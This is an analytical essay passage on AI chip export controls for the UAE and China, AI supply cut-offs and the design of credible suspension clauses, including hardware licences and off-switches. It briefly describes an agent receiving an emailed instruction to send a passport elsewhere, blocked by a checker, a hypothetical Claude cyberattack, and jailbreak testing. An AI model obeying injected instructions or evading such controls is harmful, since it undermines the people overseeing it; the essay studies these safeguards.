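On 10 July 2026 BIS eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates, which had sought American chips for years (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips. The exceptions are the country's government agencies, eight American companies (including Microsoft and OpenAI) and two Emirati ones, the state-backed AI group G42 and its cloud business, Core42.

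Unless BIS issues a subsequent notice, the approval for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS adds in its introduction to the rule that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their approval.

BIS does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that American export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know how seriously to take it. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or to put the most sensitive parts of its business under a separate board with American control. It might instead have to sell a majority stake to American investors.

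The two passages are not quite consistent, because the expiry clause makes no exception for a company that has become American. Read literally, G42 could move its legal home to Delaware in March and still lose its approval on 6 April if BIS issued no notice. BIS probably did not intend that. But BIS could also extend the approval if G42 had changed nothing. The date therefore triggers the expiry, and the demand to become American indicates what might persuade BIS to renew the approval.

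The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a renewal application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the company. If both take the full time, G42 would have to apply by 2 March to get an answer by 6 April. A missed deadline does not count as approval, so a delay would leave G42 without access to new chips.

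The test for approval is much looser than the timetable. BIS weighs American national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's record of following the rules. The Secretary doesn't have to consult the Defense Department, and the rule doesn't limit how long a renewal can last or how many G42 can receive. BIS can also change export rules without first asking for public comment. The administration could therefore renew the approval easily if it wanted to.

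### What the expiry can deter

The trigger is a date, so the approval would expire in April even if G42 had behaved perfectly. If G42 let a banned Chinese company use its chips in December, the approval would still run until April unless BIS found out and acted sooner. The date can encourage good behaviour only if G42 thinks that officials will look at its record and might refuse to renew.

The expiry also affects only new purchases, so G42 keeps the chips it already owns and has a reason to buy early. Suppose, hypothetically, that it wants 100,000 chips by the end of 2027 and receives 70,000 before April. If it then lost its approval, it would miss out on 30,000 chips instead of 100,000. Each delivery therefore reduces the loss from suspension in the earlier deterrence formula, although G42 would still need newer chips eventually.

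In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Only a first batch had reached G42 before the July rule. Under the new rule, state-backed Emirati companies can buy millions of chips, if Nvidia can supply them and the companies can build data centres during a war with Iran.

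The Saudi company Humain holds a licence that continues unless American officials revoke it, which they can do for a particular product or user. G42's approval ends automatically, so on paper G42 is more exposed to losing access. Yet June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, said it was the Saudi licence that "may be ephemeral". She expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring G42, and thinks the ambiguity will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk."

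If she is right, the demand to become American puts little pressure on G42. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, and Emirati officials reportedly told Washington that the company planned to become mostly American-owned. But those plans would mean giving up control of a national champion, and a company that expects renewal anyway has little reason to do that before it has to.

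### The earlier security conditions

G42 had accepted security conditions before. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a binding security framework that the two companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, The Jerusalem Post reported. Microsoft's president also joined G42's board.

The American government was still cautious a year later. President Trump had announced a chip deal with the UAE in May 2025, but officials who feared that China would get access to the chips held up the details. By July the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42, according to Hindustan Times' *National-Security Concerns Tie Up Trump’s U.A.E. Chips Deal*.

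When the department approved sales that November, it attached security and reporting requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that recent licences also required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. In spring 2026, the State Department was still promising access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". It also acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the company's system for controlling access to American technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

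The July rule removed most of this without repealing individual conditions, because the conditions were terms of export licences that G42 no longer needed. Just Security notes that they had included limits on remote access from China, which matter because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi without importing any.

The July rule left in force the general bans on supplying certain users and uses, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The Microsoft agreement is a private contract, so the rule presumably did not end it either. But the American government lost its simplest sanction, which was to refuse the next licence if G42 broke the terms of the last one.

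### The government's reasons and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly diplomatic and military reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presented the change as recognition of the UAE's defence partnership and support in the war against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, shot down hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In the rule, BIS also praises the UAE's export controls and its investments in the United States.

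A valuable ally can still be a risky place to send chips, and its usefulness gives officials a reason to renew its access regardless of what they learn about chips being diverted. The Azerbaijan waiver began similarly, when the United States needed help in another war.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that, according to reports, career staff at the Commerce Department had warned that the technology could end up in China and the administration had overruled them. She also pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the international export-control groups whose members normally receive such favourable treatment.

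In another letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), two House Democrats asked whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had agreed to the change and requested any records of dissent. They said Commerce had offered no evidence that the UAE had cut off AI cooperation with China.

Both letters also raised a possible conflict of interest. Days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict.

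Warren took her account of the staff warnings from a news report, and the warnings are not public, so it is hard to judge the strength of the evidence behind them. The report is plausible because officials had delayed the same deal over the same worry a year earlier. Supporters of the deal answer that refusing to sell the UAE American technology would push it towards China. That is a serious argument for selling chips but a weaker one for dropping the conditions.

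In Obstfeld's terms, the letters are meant to raise the cost of renewal for the people who would sign it. They may have some effect, because the April date gives critics an occasion to demand an explanation, which a permanent approval would not.

### A limit on remote access returns

Four months later the government brought back part of the limit on Chinese access through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

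*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the rule. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

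The limit applies worldwide. G42's approval should not exempt the company, because the July rule left this kind of restriction in force for approved buyers. G42 could still sell a smaller amount of computing power to Chinese customers, and the limit does not cover systems that only recommend products or content.

The new limit depends on what a data centre does, unlike G42's expiry date, and can apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later starts to provide restricted access must first get BIS's permission. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company in 2028, it could break the rule without buying another chip.

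The rule also requires an exporter to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, Holland & Knight reads the rule to mean that the exporter is legally presumed to know about the restricted use. National Law Review calls the missing information a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that refuses to answer puts its supply at risk, much as a missing certificate would stop access in the amended version of the invented clause.

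BIS still has to catch companies that lie, and its recent record is not encouraging. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, four former Commerce officials described failures to act on evidence. One said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that nothing followed. The officials were anonymous and critical of their former bosses, but public records confirm one of their claims, that more than a year had passed since BIS last added a company to its Entity List, the main American blacklist for exports.

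Smuggling is also hard to measure. CBS News cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. With so much uncertainty about past breaches, BIS can hardly know how likely it is to detect the next one, and that likelihood limits how much any cut-off can deter, even one that is never waived.

The November rule also shows that reinterpretation can make a restriction stricter. An older rule controlled chips "for an entity" based in China, which some companies may have thought covered only chips delivered to such an entity. BIS now says the rule always covered purchases on the entity's behalf too, and advises companies that broke it because they read it more narrowly to report themselves. Most examples of reinterpretation in AI policies and aid laws have favoured the party that wanted to continue. Here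 BIS controls the interpretation and wants to stop the activity, so it read the rule more strictly.

The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so for 18 months the written law required licences that BIS had said it would not ask for. This was effectively a waiver for everyone, with no end date and so no need for BIS to renew it.

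### Yearly permission for chip factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan make chips at factories in China that depend on American equipment. They used to be able to import it without applying for permission for each shipment, under a scheme for trusted buyers known as "validated end-users". In 2023 the United States made this arrangement indefinite for the two Korean companies.

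In August 2025 BIS announced it would withdraw the Korean companies' permission at the end of the year, and TSMC learned soon afterwards that its factory in Nanjing would lose its permission too. BIS said it planned to license enough equipment to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Around the turn of the year, it gave all three companies annual licences for 2026.

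The factories could therefore keep operating, but the withdrawal reversed the default, so the shipments now stop unless an official approves another year. Somebody who looked only for interrupted production might miss this change.

This probably affects investment more than daily production, because a chip factory takes years to build and pay off. Suppose a company is considering a $5 billion expansion that would take five years to pay off. If the chance of renewal is 90% each year, the chance of four renewals in a row is only about 66%, and a sensible company might build elsewhere. Loan covenants similarly reduce investment even when the lender never calls in the loan.

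An actual refusal would also hurt American interests, because the Korean factories supply a large share of the world's memory chips and a sudden stop could raise prices for American computer makers. A complete cut-off is therefore a less credible threat than a refusal to license upgrades, which would cost American buyers much less. BIS appears to have designed the licences with this in mind.

### The rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies

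A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary with a different name and buy restricted goods through it. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If a listed company owned 60% of a chip designer, for example, an American supplier would have to treat the designer as if it were listed too.

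Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which China also postponed some of its controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026, when the restrictions would return unless BIS acted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the restrictions from 9 November to 10 January 2027. The notice lists the earlier dates but gives no reason for the extension. It was scheduled for publication on 9 November, the day the restrictions were due to return.

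The extension is only about two months, compared with a year for the first suspension. A short extension means the rule could return sooner, and it gives American negotiators another chance to use that threat. If they agree to more two-month extensions, however, China may reasonably stop believing that the rule will ever return. The uncertainty is also a nuisance for exporters, who have to be ready in January to check the ownership of thousands of customers for a rule that may not apply.

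The affiliates can do little to affect the outcome, because a Chinese subsidiary could keep or lose its suppliers depending on how trade talks go, whether or not it has diverted chips. The threat gives the Chinese government a reason to keep its side of the truce, but does little to deter individual companies from diverting chips.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters more because BIS had not added any company to the Entity List in over a year. With the rule in force, a new subsidiary of a listed company is restricted from the start. Without it, BIS has to find the subsidiary and add it to the list.

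### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause on general intelligence

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and received rights to use its technology. Until 2025, if OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), those rights would not have covered that system or later ones. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened. OpenAI had the opposite incentive from a developer with a pause commitment. It stood to gain from an early declaration, because it would no longer have to share its most valuable technology.

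The definition left room for disagreement over whether "most economically valuable work" included physical work such as plumbing or only work done at a computer. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before, under which OpenAI would need systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow system that predicted share prices could pass the test, and a highly intelligent one that OpenAI gave away could fail it.

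In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the clause. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off on its own. A declaration would also have much smaller consequences. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft.

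OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the clause further in April 2026. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032, although it was no longer exclusive. A declaration of AGI would therefore have far less effect on payments between them.

Nobody had broken the agreement, and OpenAI had not declared AGI. Both companies had good reasons to change the clause before it applied. Microsoft could hardly plan its products around a technology that a board vote might take away, and OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to a corporate restructuring. The clause probably helped OpenAI in those negotiations, because Microsoft would have valued removing the threat of a cut-off, though it is unclear how much it helped.

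OpenAI had originally presented the exclusion as a way to keep AGI under the control of a non-profit with a duty to humanity, not just as a commercial term. Farrell and Maskin's theory explains why such a promise is fragile. Both companies could gain by changing it, and the public, its intended beneficiary, took no part in the negotiations. An expert panel can make a determination more honest, but it can't stop the parties from agreeing that it no longer matters.

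### When suppliers cut off customers

Contracts for access to models usually let the supplier choose whether to suspend access, as Anthropic's commercial terms do. OpenAI's consumer terms also let the company suspend or close an account if it decides that the user has broken the terms, that the law requires doing so, or that the use could cause harm.

Suppliers use these powers against large customers, although competition is sometimes a more obvious motive than safety. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said it received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

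That August, Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which ban customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. This let it punish the alleged breach without stopping work it thought useful. An automatic clause would have had to include that exception in advance.

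OpenAI made a similar choice about Cursor, another maker of programming tools. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. This gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, far longer than Windsurf had, and gave both sides time to bargain.

These cases show that a supplier will cut off an important customer when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so for the public's benefit. Anthropic lost Windsurf's fees, but avoided supplying a company that its main competitor was about to own. If a large customer that posed no competitive threat let unvetted staff use a dangerous model, a supplier that enforced the rule by cutting it off would also lose fees, but would gain much less.

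The supplier of a data centre can have mixed motives too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX lets Anthropic use its Colossus 1 data centre, has claimed the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. His statement alone does not establish what the contract allows. If the right works as he says, somebody would have to decide what counts as harm to humanity, and Musk also owns an AI developer that competes with Anthropic. If Claude carried out a cyberattack that affected a few companies, Musk might consider that sufficient reason to take the data centre back, while Anthropic might think he was using it as a pretext.

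Even so, the threat could have some force. Anthropic would need to find another large data centre quickly, and it can't prevent a cut-off just by amending its own safety policy. But an owner who can use a vague trigger for commercial reasons may enforce it when no serious harm has occurred, or ignore serious harm while the lease is profitable.

The table sets out what happens under each arrangement if nobody makes a decision.

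| Arrangement | What ends access | If nobody acts | Who can prevent the cut-off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's licence-free chips | The date, 6 April 2027 | Access to new chips ends | BIS, or the Commerce Secretary on an application | Approval in force since July 2026 |
| Chip factories in China | The end of an annual licence | Equipment shipments stop | BIS | Annual licences replaced standing permission for 2026 |
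| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | The date, first 9 November 2026 | Restrictions on affiliates return | BIS | Extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Microsoft's rights before October 2025 | OpenAI's board declares AGI | Microsoft keeps its rights | OpenAI's board | Renegotiated before any declaration |
| Windsurf's direct access to Claude | Anthropic's decision | Access continues | Anthropic | Mostly cut in June 2025, later restored |
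| OpenAI's access to Claude | Anthropic's decision after an alleged breach | Access continues | Anthropic | Withdrawn in August 2025, except for some testing |
| Colossus 1, as Musk described it | A decision that Anthropic's AI has harmed humanity | Access continues | Apparently the data centre's owner | A claimed right |

The three government arrangements end automatically on set dates, so they can expire even when a company has done nothing wrong. The private cut-offs depend more directly on what a customer has done or who owns it, but the supplier has to choose to act. The November limit on remote access comes closest to being both automatic and tied to conduct, because a licence is required depending on how the chips are used, and a data centre's failure to answer questions can delay its supply.

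## Design features that make a suspension clause credible

To be stronger than an expiry date or a supplier's discretion, a suspension clause would have to stop access automatically in response to the customer's conduct. It would also have to address silent waivers, missing findings, rewritten rules, vague exceptions and endless renewals.

Each feature below closes at least one of those routes. The evidence comes mostly from loans, aid laws and treaties, and several of the AI proposals have not been put into practice.

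### A trigger that people can observe

The invented clause leaves room to argue about what counts as "using" the Model. The companies would have much less to argue about if the trigger were a sign-in by a person or device not on a registered list.

A narrow reading of a suspension clause is harder to defend when the trigger is observable. When India and Pakistan announced nuclear tests, there was no doubt that the sanctions applied. Earlier, American presidents had been able to keep certifying Pakistan by reading the word "possess" narrowly.

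However, an easily observed event may be a poor guide to the danger. A contractor could borrow an employee's laptop, and the log would look normal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar trade-off for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. A fixed date for raising the cap is easy to verify but is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments would disagree about how much is enough. A long period without AI-related incidents is easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A rival of the Customer could likewise trigger the clause with a stolen password.

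### Checking each action before it happens

Software can sometimes prevent a breach, which leaves nothing to waive. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed such a system for AI agents, programs that take actions such as booking hotels. The parties write their terms in a precise formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

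In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend up to 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating, which comes back as 5. A second request returns the same recorded rating, so the agent books a different hotel rated 8. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too.

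The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros in escrow, so neither side controls the money until the work is done. The agency gets paid once its agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund automatically.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their code and proofs, but so far the design covers only one agent under one contract. It enforces whatever the parties wrote, including their mistakes. Questions of judgement go to an "expert" chosen at signing, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and the system treats the expert's verdict as true even if it was based on misleadingly flattering photographs. The system could keep an unregistered laptop away from the Model, but it couldn't detect a contractor reading over someone's shoulder. Writing a formal test for whether a new AI model is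 dangerous would be harder still.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system in which a registry links each agent to a legally responsible person and software checks the agent's actions against its legal terms as the agent works. The system includes a way to revoke an agent's authority. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

### An outside decision with a deadline

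When software can't settle whether a breach occurred, someone with no stake in the answer should decide by a fixed date. The contract should state what happens if that date passes without a decision. In 2013, the American law that cuts off aid after a military coup had none of these features, so officials never had to decide whether the military takeover in Egypt was a coup.

An outside auditor needs good access and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with access. But the law firm also warns that if competing developers agree to slow down, a court could treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A shared outside body with the power to pause every developer would therefore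 be legally safer if a government created it.

A deadline can also force a decision on weak evidence, and when breaches are rare, many alarms are false. Suppose the Auditor checks 10,000 customer records, of which 100 contain a breach. Its software flags 80% of the records with breaches and 2% of the others. That makes 80 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 71% of the alarms are false. If a slower review then clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the correct ones, 76 real breaches and about 20 false alarms remain. The first alarm should therefore trigger only a mild restriction, and harsher ones should wait until after the review.

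The danger of false alarms is much greater with automatic degradation, a proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One answer is that important American assets could lock or shut down if there is credible evidence of an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut the power to crucial military data centres. But a rival could fake the evidence to disable the data centres just before attacking.

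An override would protect against such a trick, but it would also give the United States a way to escape the punishment. Locking the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them makes a mistake less harmful but also weakens the threat. Patell and Guest describe the idea as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

### A waiver that somebody else controls

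Loan covenants still matter even though they are waived so often, largely because the lender decides whether to waive a breach. The Developer has less at stake in a breach than a lender does, so an independent panel would be better placed to decide on waivers. The panel should also have to approve changes to the rule. Otherwise the two companies could renegotiate the duty away, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with much of their clause on artificial general intelligence.

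A panel could abuse its power too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse this problem for AI chips that work only while certain governments keep renewing their permission. If every government has to agree, any one of them can threaten to stop the chips to win concessions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a licence from any one of several governments could be enough, but then a country with one ally among those governments could almost always keep its chips running.

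Suppose five governments each have an independent 10% chance of refusing a given renewal. If all five must agree to renew, the chips have a 41% chance of stopping. If any three are enough, the chance is about 0.9%, and if any one is enough, it is 0.001%. Real governments would not decide independently, but the voting rule matters as much as who votes. Aarne and Petrie suggest a majority for extending existing rules, though with only three voters, two could still combine against the third.

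A third party can also hold valuable assets. In the escrow that Patell and Guest describe, the United States would hand over money or other resources and lose them if it broke its promise. Damage to a country's reputation hurts only if voters or allies care, whereas a forfeited deposit is a direct loss. But the escrow raises three problems:

- If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, the United States could wait for it and then break the promise. They suggest that it could instead keep AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely.
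- A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.
- An aggressive country could take its deposit back by force, unless the holder destroyed it quickly.

Escrow may suit AI developers better than states because a company is less able to seize its own deposit. The size of the deposit would still be difficult to set. A developer would forfeit 50 million dollars to release a model worth 200 million, so the deposit would have to grow with the developer's revenue.

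### Waivers that run out and get harder to renew

If the panel must publish each waiver with its reasons, nobody can let a breach pass quietly, and whoever signs the waiver has to face criticism. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, criticism seems to have discouraged cheating even when the victims forgave it. But giving reasons can become routine, as it did with the State Department's incomplete reports on Azerbaijan. Requiring the panel to state what has changed since the last waiver would make it harder to reuse old text. The panel could withhold technical details until the customer has fixed the problem, so that attackers don't learn of an open weakness.

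A short waiver gives people regular chances to refuse renewal, but Azerbaijan's waiver lapsed only once in more than twenty years. A limit on renewals would have forced a different decision much earlier. The limit has to apply to the waiver, not the restriction. The New START treaty, which restricted American and Russian nuclear weapons, could be extended by no more than five years. The two countries used that extension, and the treaty has now expired, along with its restrictions.

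A limit can also be too strict, as with the nuclear sanctions that Congress softened within months. Once the renewals run out, letting a more senior body consider an exception would be safer than leaving the parties no option but to abandon the rule.

Waiver conditions that get stricter with each renewal can make repair cheaper than delay. Suppose the Customer saves $10,000 each month that it leaves a security gap open. If a monthly waiver costs $4,000, the Customer will keep renewing for as long as the panel allows. If the price doubles each time, the Customer will pay $4,000 and then $8,000, but it will fix the gap rather than pay $16,000. Closer monitoring or fewer permitted users would also work in place of a fee.

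Lenders impose stricter terms after a breach, and companies change their behaviour, which gives some indirect support for conditions that get stricter at each renewal. But that evidence concerns stricter terms in general, not repeated increases. Rising conditions would also be unfair to a customer who can't fix the gap because a supplier is late. The panel could borrow the UN's test and hold the conditions steady when the delay is outside the customer's control. Any fee should go to somebody other than the Developer, which would otherwise profit from each delay.

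### Access that ends unless somebody renews it

Monthly certification, like the snapback on Iran, prevents anyone from blocking a suspension by doing nothing. But somebody still has to be able to disconnect the Customer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that existing policies on interrupting AI assume this ability exists. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build it and to describe when they would use it, with a caveat for critical infrastructure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build an international "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before they need it.

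One way to build part of a suspension clause is to make AI chips run only under a licence that expires. A regulator would issue a signed digital licence for a named chip, valid until a set date or for a set amount of computation. The chip would check the signature and work until the licence ran out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the licence could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had not reported the chip's location or activity.

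*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours licensing a chip for a fixed budget of computation, and calls this mechanism a pause button. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, with a budget of 10^21 operations, could run at full speed for about twelve days before it needed a new licence.

Unlike G42's approval, which covers only new purchases, a licence inside the chip would also control the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

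No government can yet enforce a suspension through today's AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". The closest commercial product it mentions is Intel On Demand, which switches features of a chip on or off. One proposed design would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Another would scatter thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. New hardware usually takes years to design and make, and replacing the older AI chips takes longer still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a firmware update might add licences to existing chips sooner.

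A default that stops the activity can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a storm cut the connection to the licensing office, a hospital's AI system might fail. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences that last for days, leaving time to restore the connection or deliver a new licence by hand. The regulator would also need several copies of its digital keys, since destroying them all would disable the chips permanently. Anyone who stole the keys could renew licences forever, so using them should require several independent parties to act together.

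An expired chip could also fall back to a small set of safe tasks instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie like this option but warn that early versions would be technically very challenging. In their basic design, the rules inside each chip expire after about three months, and a majority of the approving governments can extend them. A government could still cheat, for example by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres, and then claiming that the chips involved had been lost.

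They also explain why strong automatic enforcement might make a treaty less stable. In their model, two rival states each value keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. The race has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to cheat has a chance *q* of winning if it doesn't. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, the agreement holds while *q* is below about 74%. When states only inspect each other, an honest state can leave the agreement as soon as it catches a cheat. When the chips themselves enforce the rules, the honest state may need months to unlock its own chips, which gives the cheat a longer lead. If that longer lead raised *q* to 80%, the left side would be 1.08 and a state would gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable,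 provided inspection is enough to manage the risks.

### A suspension small enough to use

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for customers worldwide, including Americans. It was reportedly responding to a government order to allow only US nationals access, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), which advises lawyers to reconsider their suspension clauses.

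A cut-off can also affect people who have no contract with the developer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* reports that companies selling services built on other firms' models often learn of a restriction at the same time as everyone else. Their customers may learn even later. The article recommends that contracts address this risk with safeguards and exit rights. A hospital that depends on such a service might also want a tested fallback.

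Officials and suppliers hesitate to impose a very damaging suspension, so a smaller one may be more credible. OpenAI chose a middle course with Cursor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Ends Partnership With Cursor After SpaceX Acquisition* reports that OpenAI withheld future models immediately but kept existing ones available for the longest notice period its contract allowed. This gave developers who used Cursor time to adapt, while still imposing some of the loss on Cursor at once.

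A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one, but only if it is rarely waived. In the earlier example, the Customer gained 30 from a breach and lost only 28 on average, because the Developer waived 65% of full suspensions. If the Customer loses 50 from a partial suspension instead of 100 from a full one, but the panel waives only 10% of them, the average loss is 36 and the Customer complies.

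A mild suspension is also easier to impose if it carries no accusation. A California bill that failed in 2026 would have paused an AI service when a user was in crisis. *The Law of Stop* notes that the company could not have described the pause to the user as a punishment. A first alarm under the invented clause could likewise be treated as a routine check that implies no guilt.

### Notice before the rule changes

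Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing a model that had to meet it. A long notice period would have made such a late change less useful. A stronger protection would apply a weaker rule only to models the developer starts training after the notice period. Congress used a related method when it made the Pentagon keep measuring weapons costs against the original estimate as well as the latest one.

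A notice period can fail if nobody has the power to object during it, so changes that weaken the rule should also need an outsider's consent. Changes that make the rule stricter can take effect sooner, because a developer that discovers a new danger should not have to wait three months to respond.

Treaties use notice periods to slow withdrawal. Finke recommends a four-month period for an agreement to limit AI, because a country outside the agreement might start building a large data centre and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had a shorter notice period.

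North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind before the notice period ended. It left ten years later, though many members don't accept that it did so legally. The notice period gave other governments time to respond, but it could not keep a determined country in the treaty. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons goes further, because a member involved in an armed conflict cannot leave until the conflict ends. This rule removes flexibility in the kind of emergency where a government might most want a nuclear weapon, and no country that has nuclear weapons has joined.

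### Conditions for restoring access

A suspension with no stated end can become an excuse for taking advantage of the suspended party. If the enforcer alone decides when the problem is solved, it can restore access too soon as a favour. Written conditions for restoring access reduce both risks, especially if somebody has to check within a few days of a request whether they have been met.

A test can still give a misleading result. Finke cites an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A developer that had resumed after the first result would have been too confident.

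Nobody can yet specify what would make it safe to relax an international limit on AI. Finke surveys eight existing treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. Under the proposal, the limits would take effect first, and a new organisation would have five years to draft "relaxation conditions" that would allow members to raise the cap on computing power. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control.

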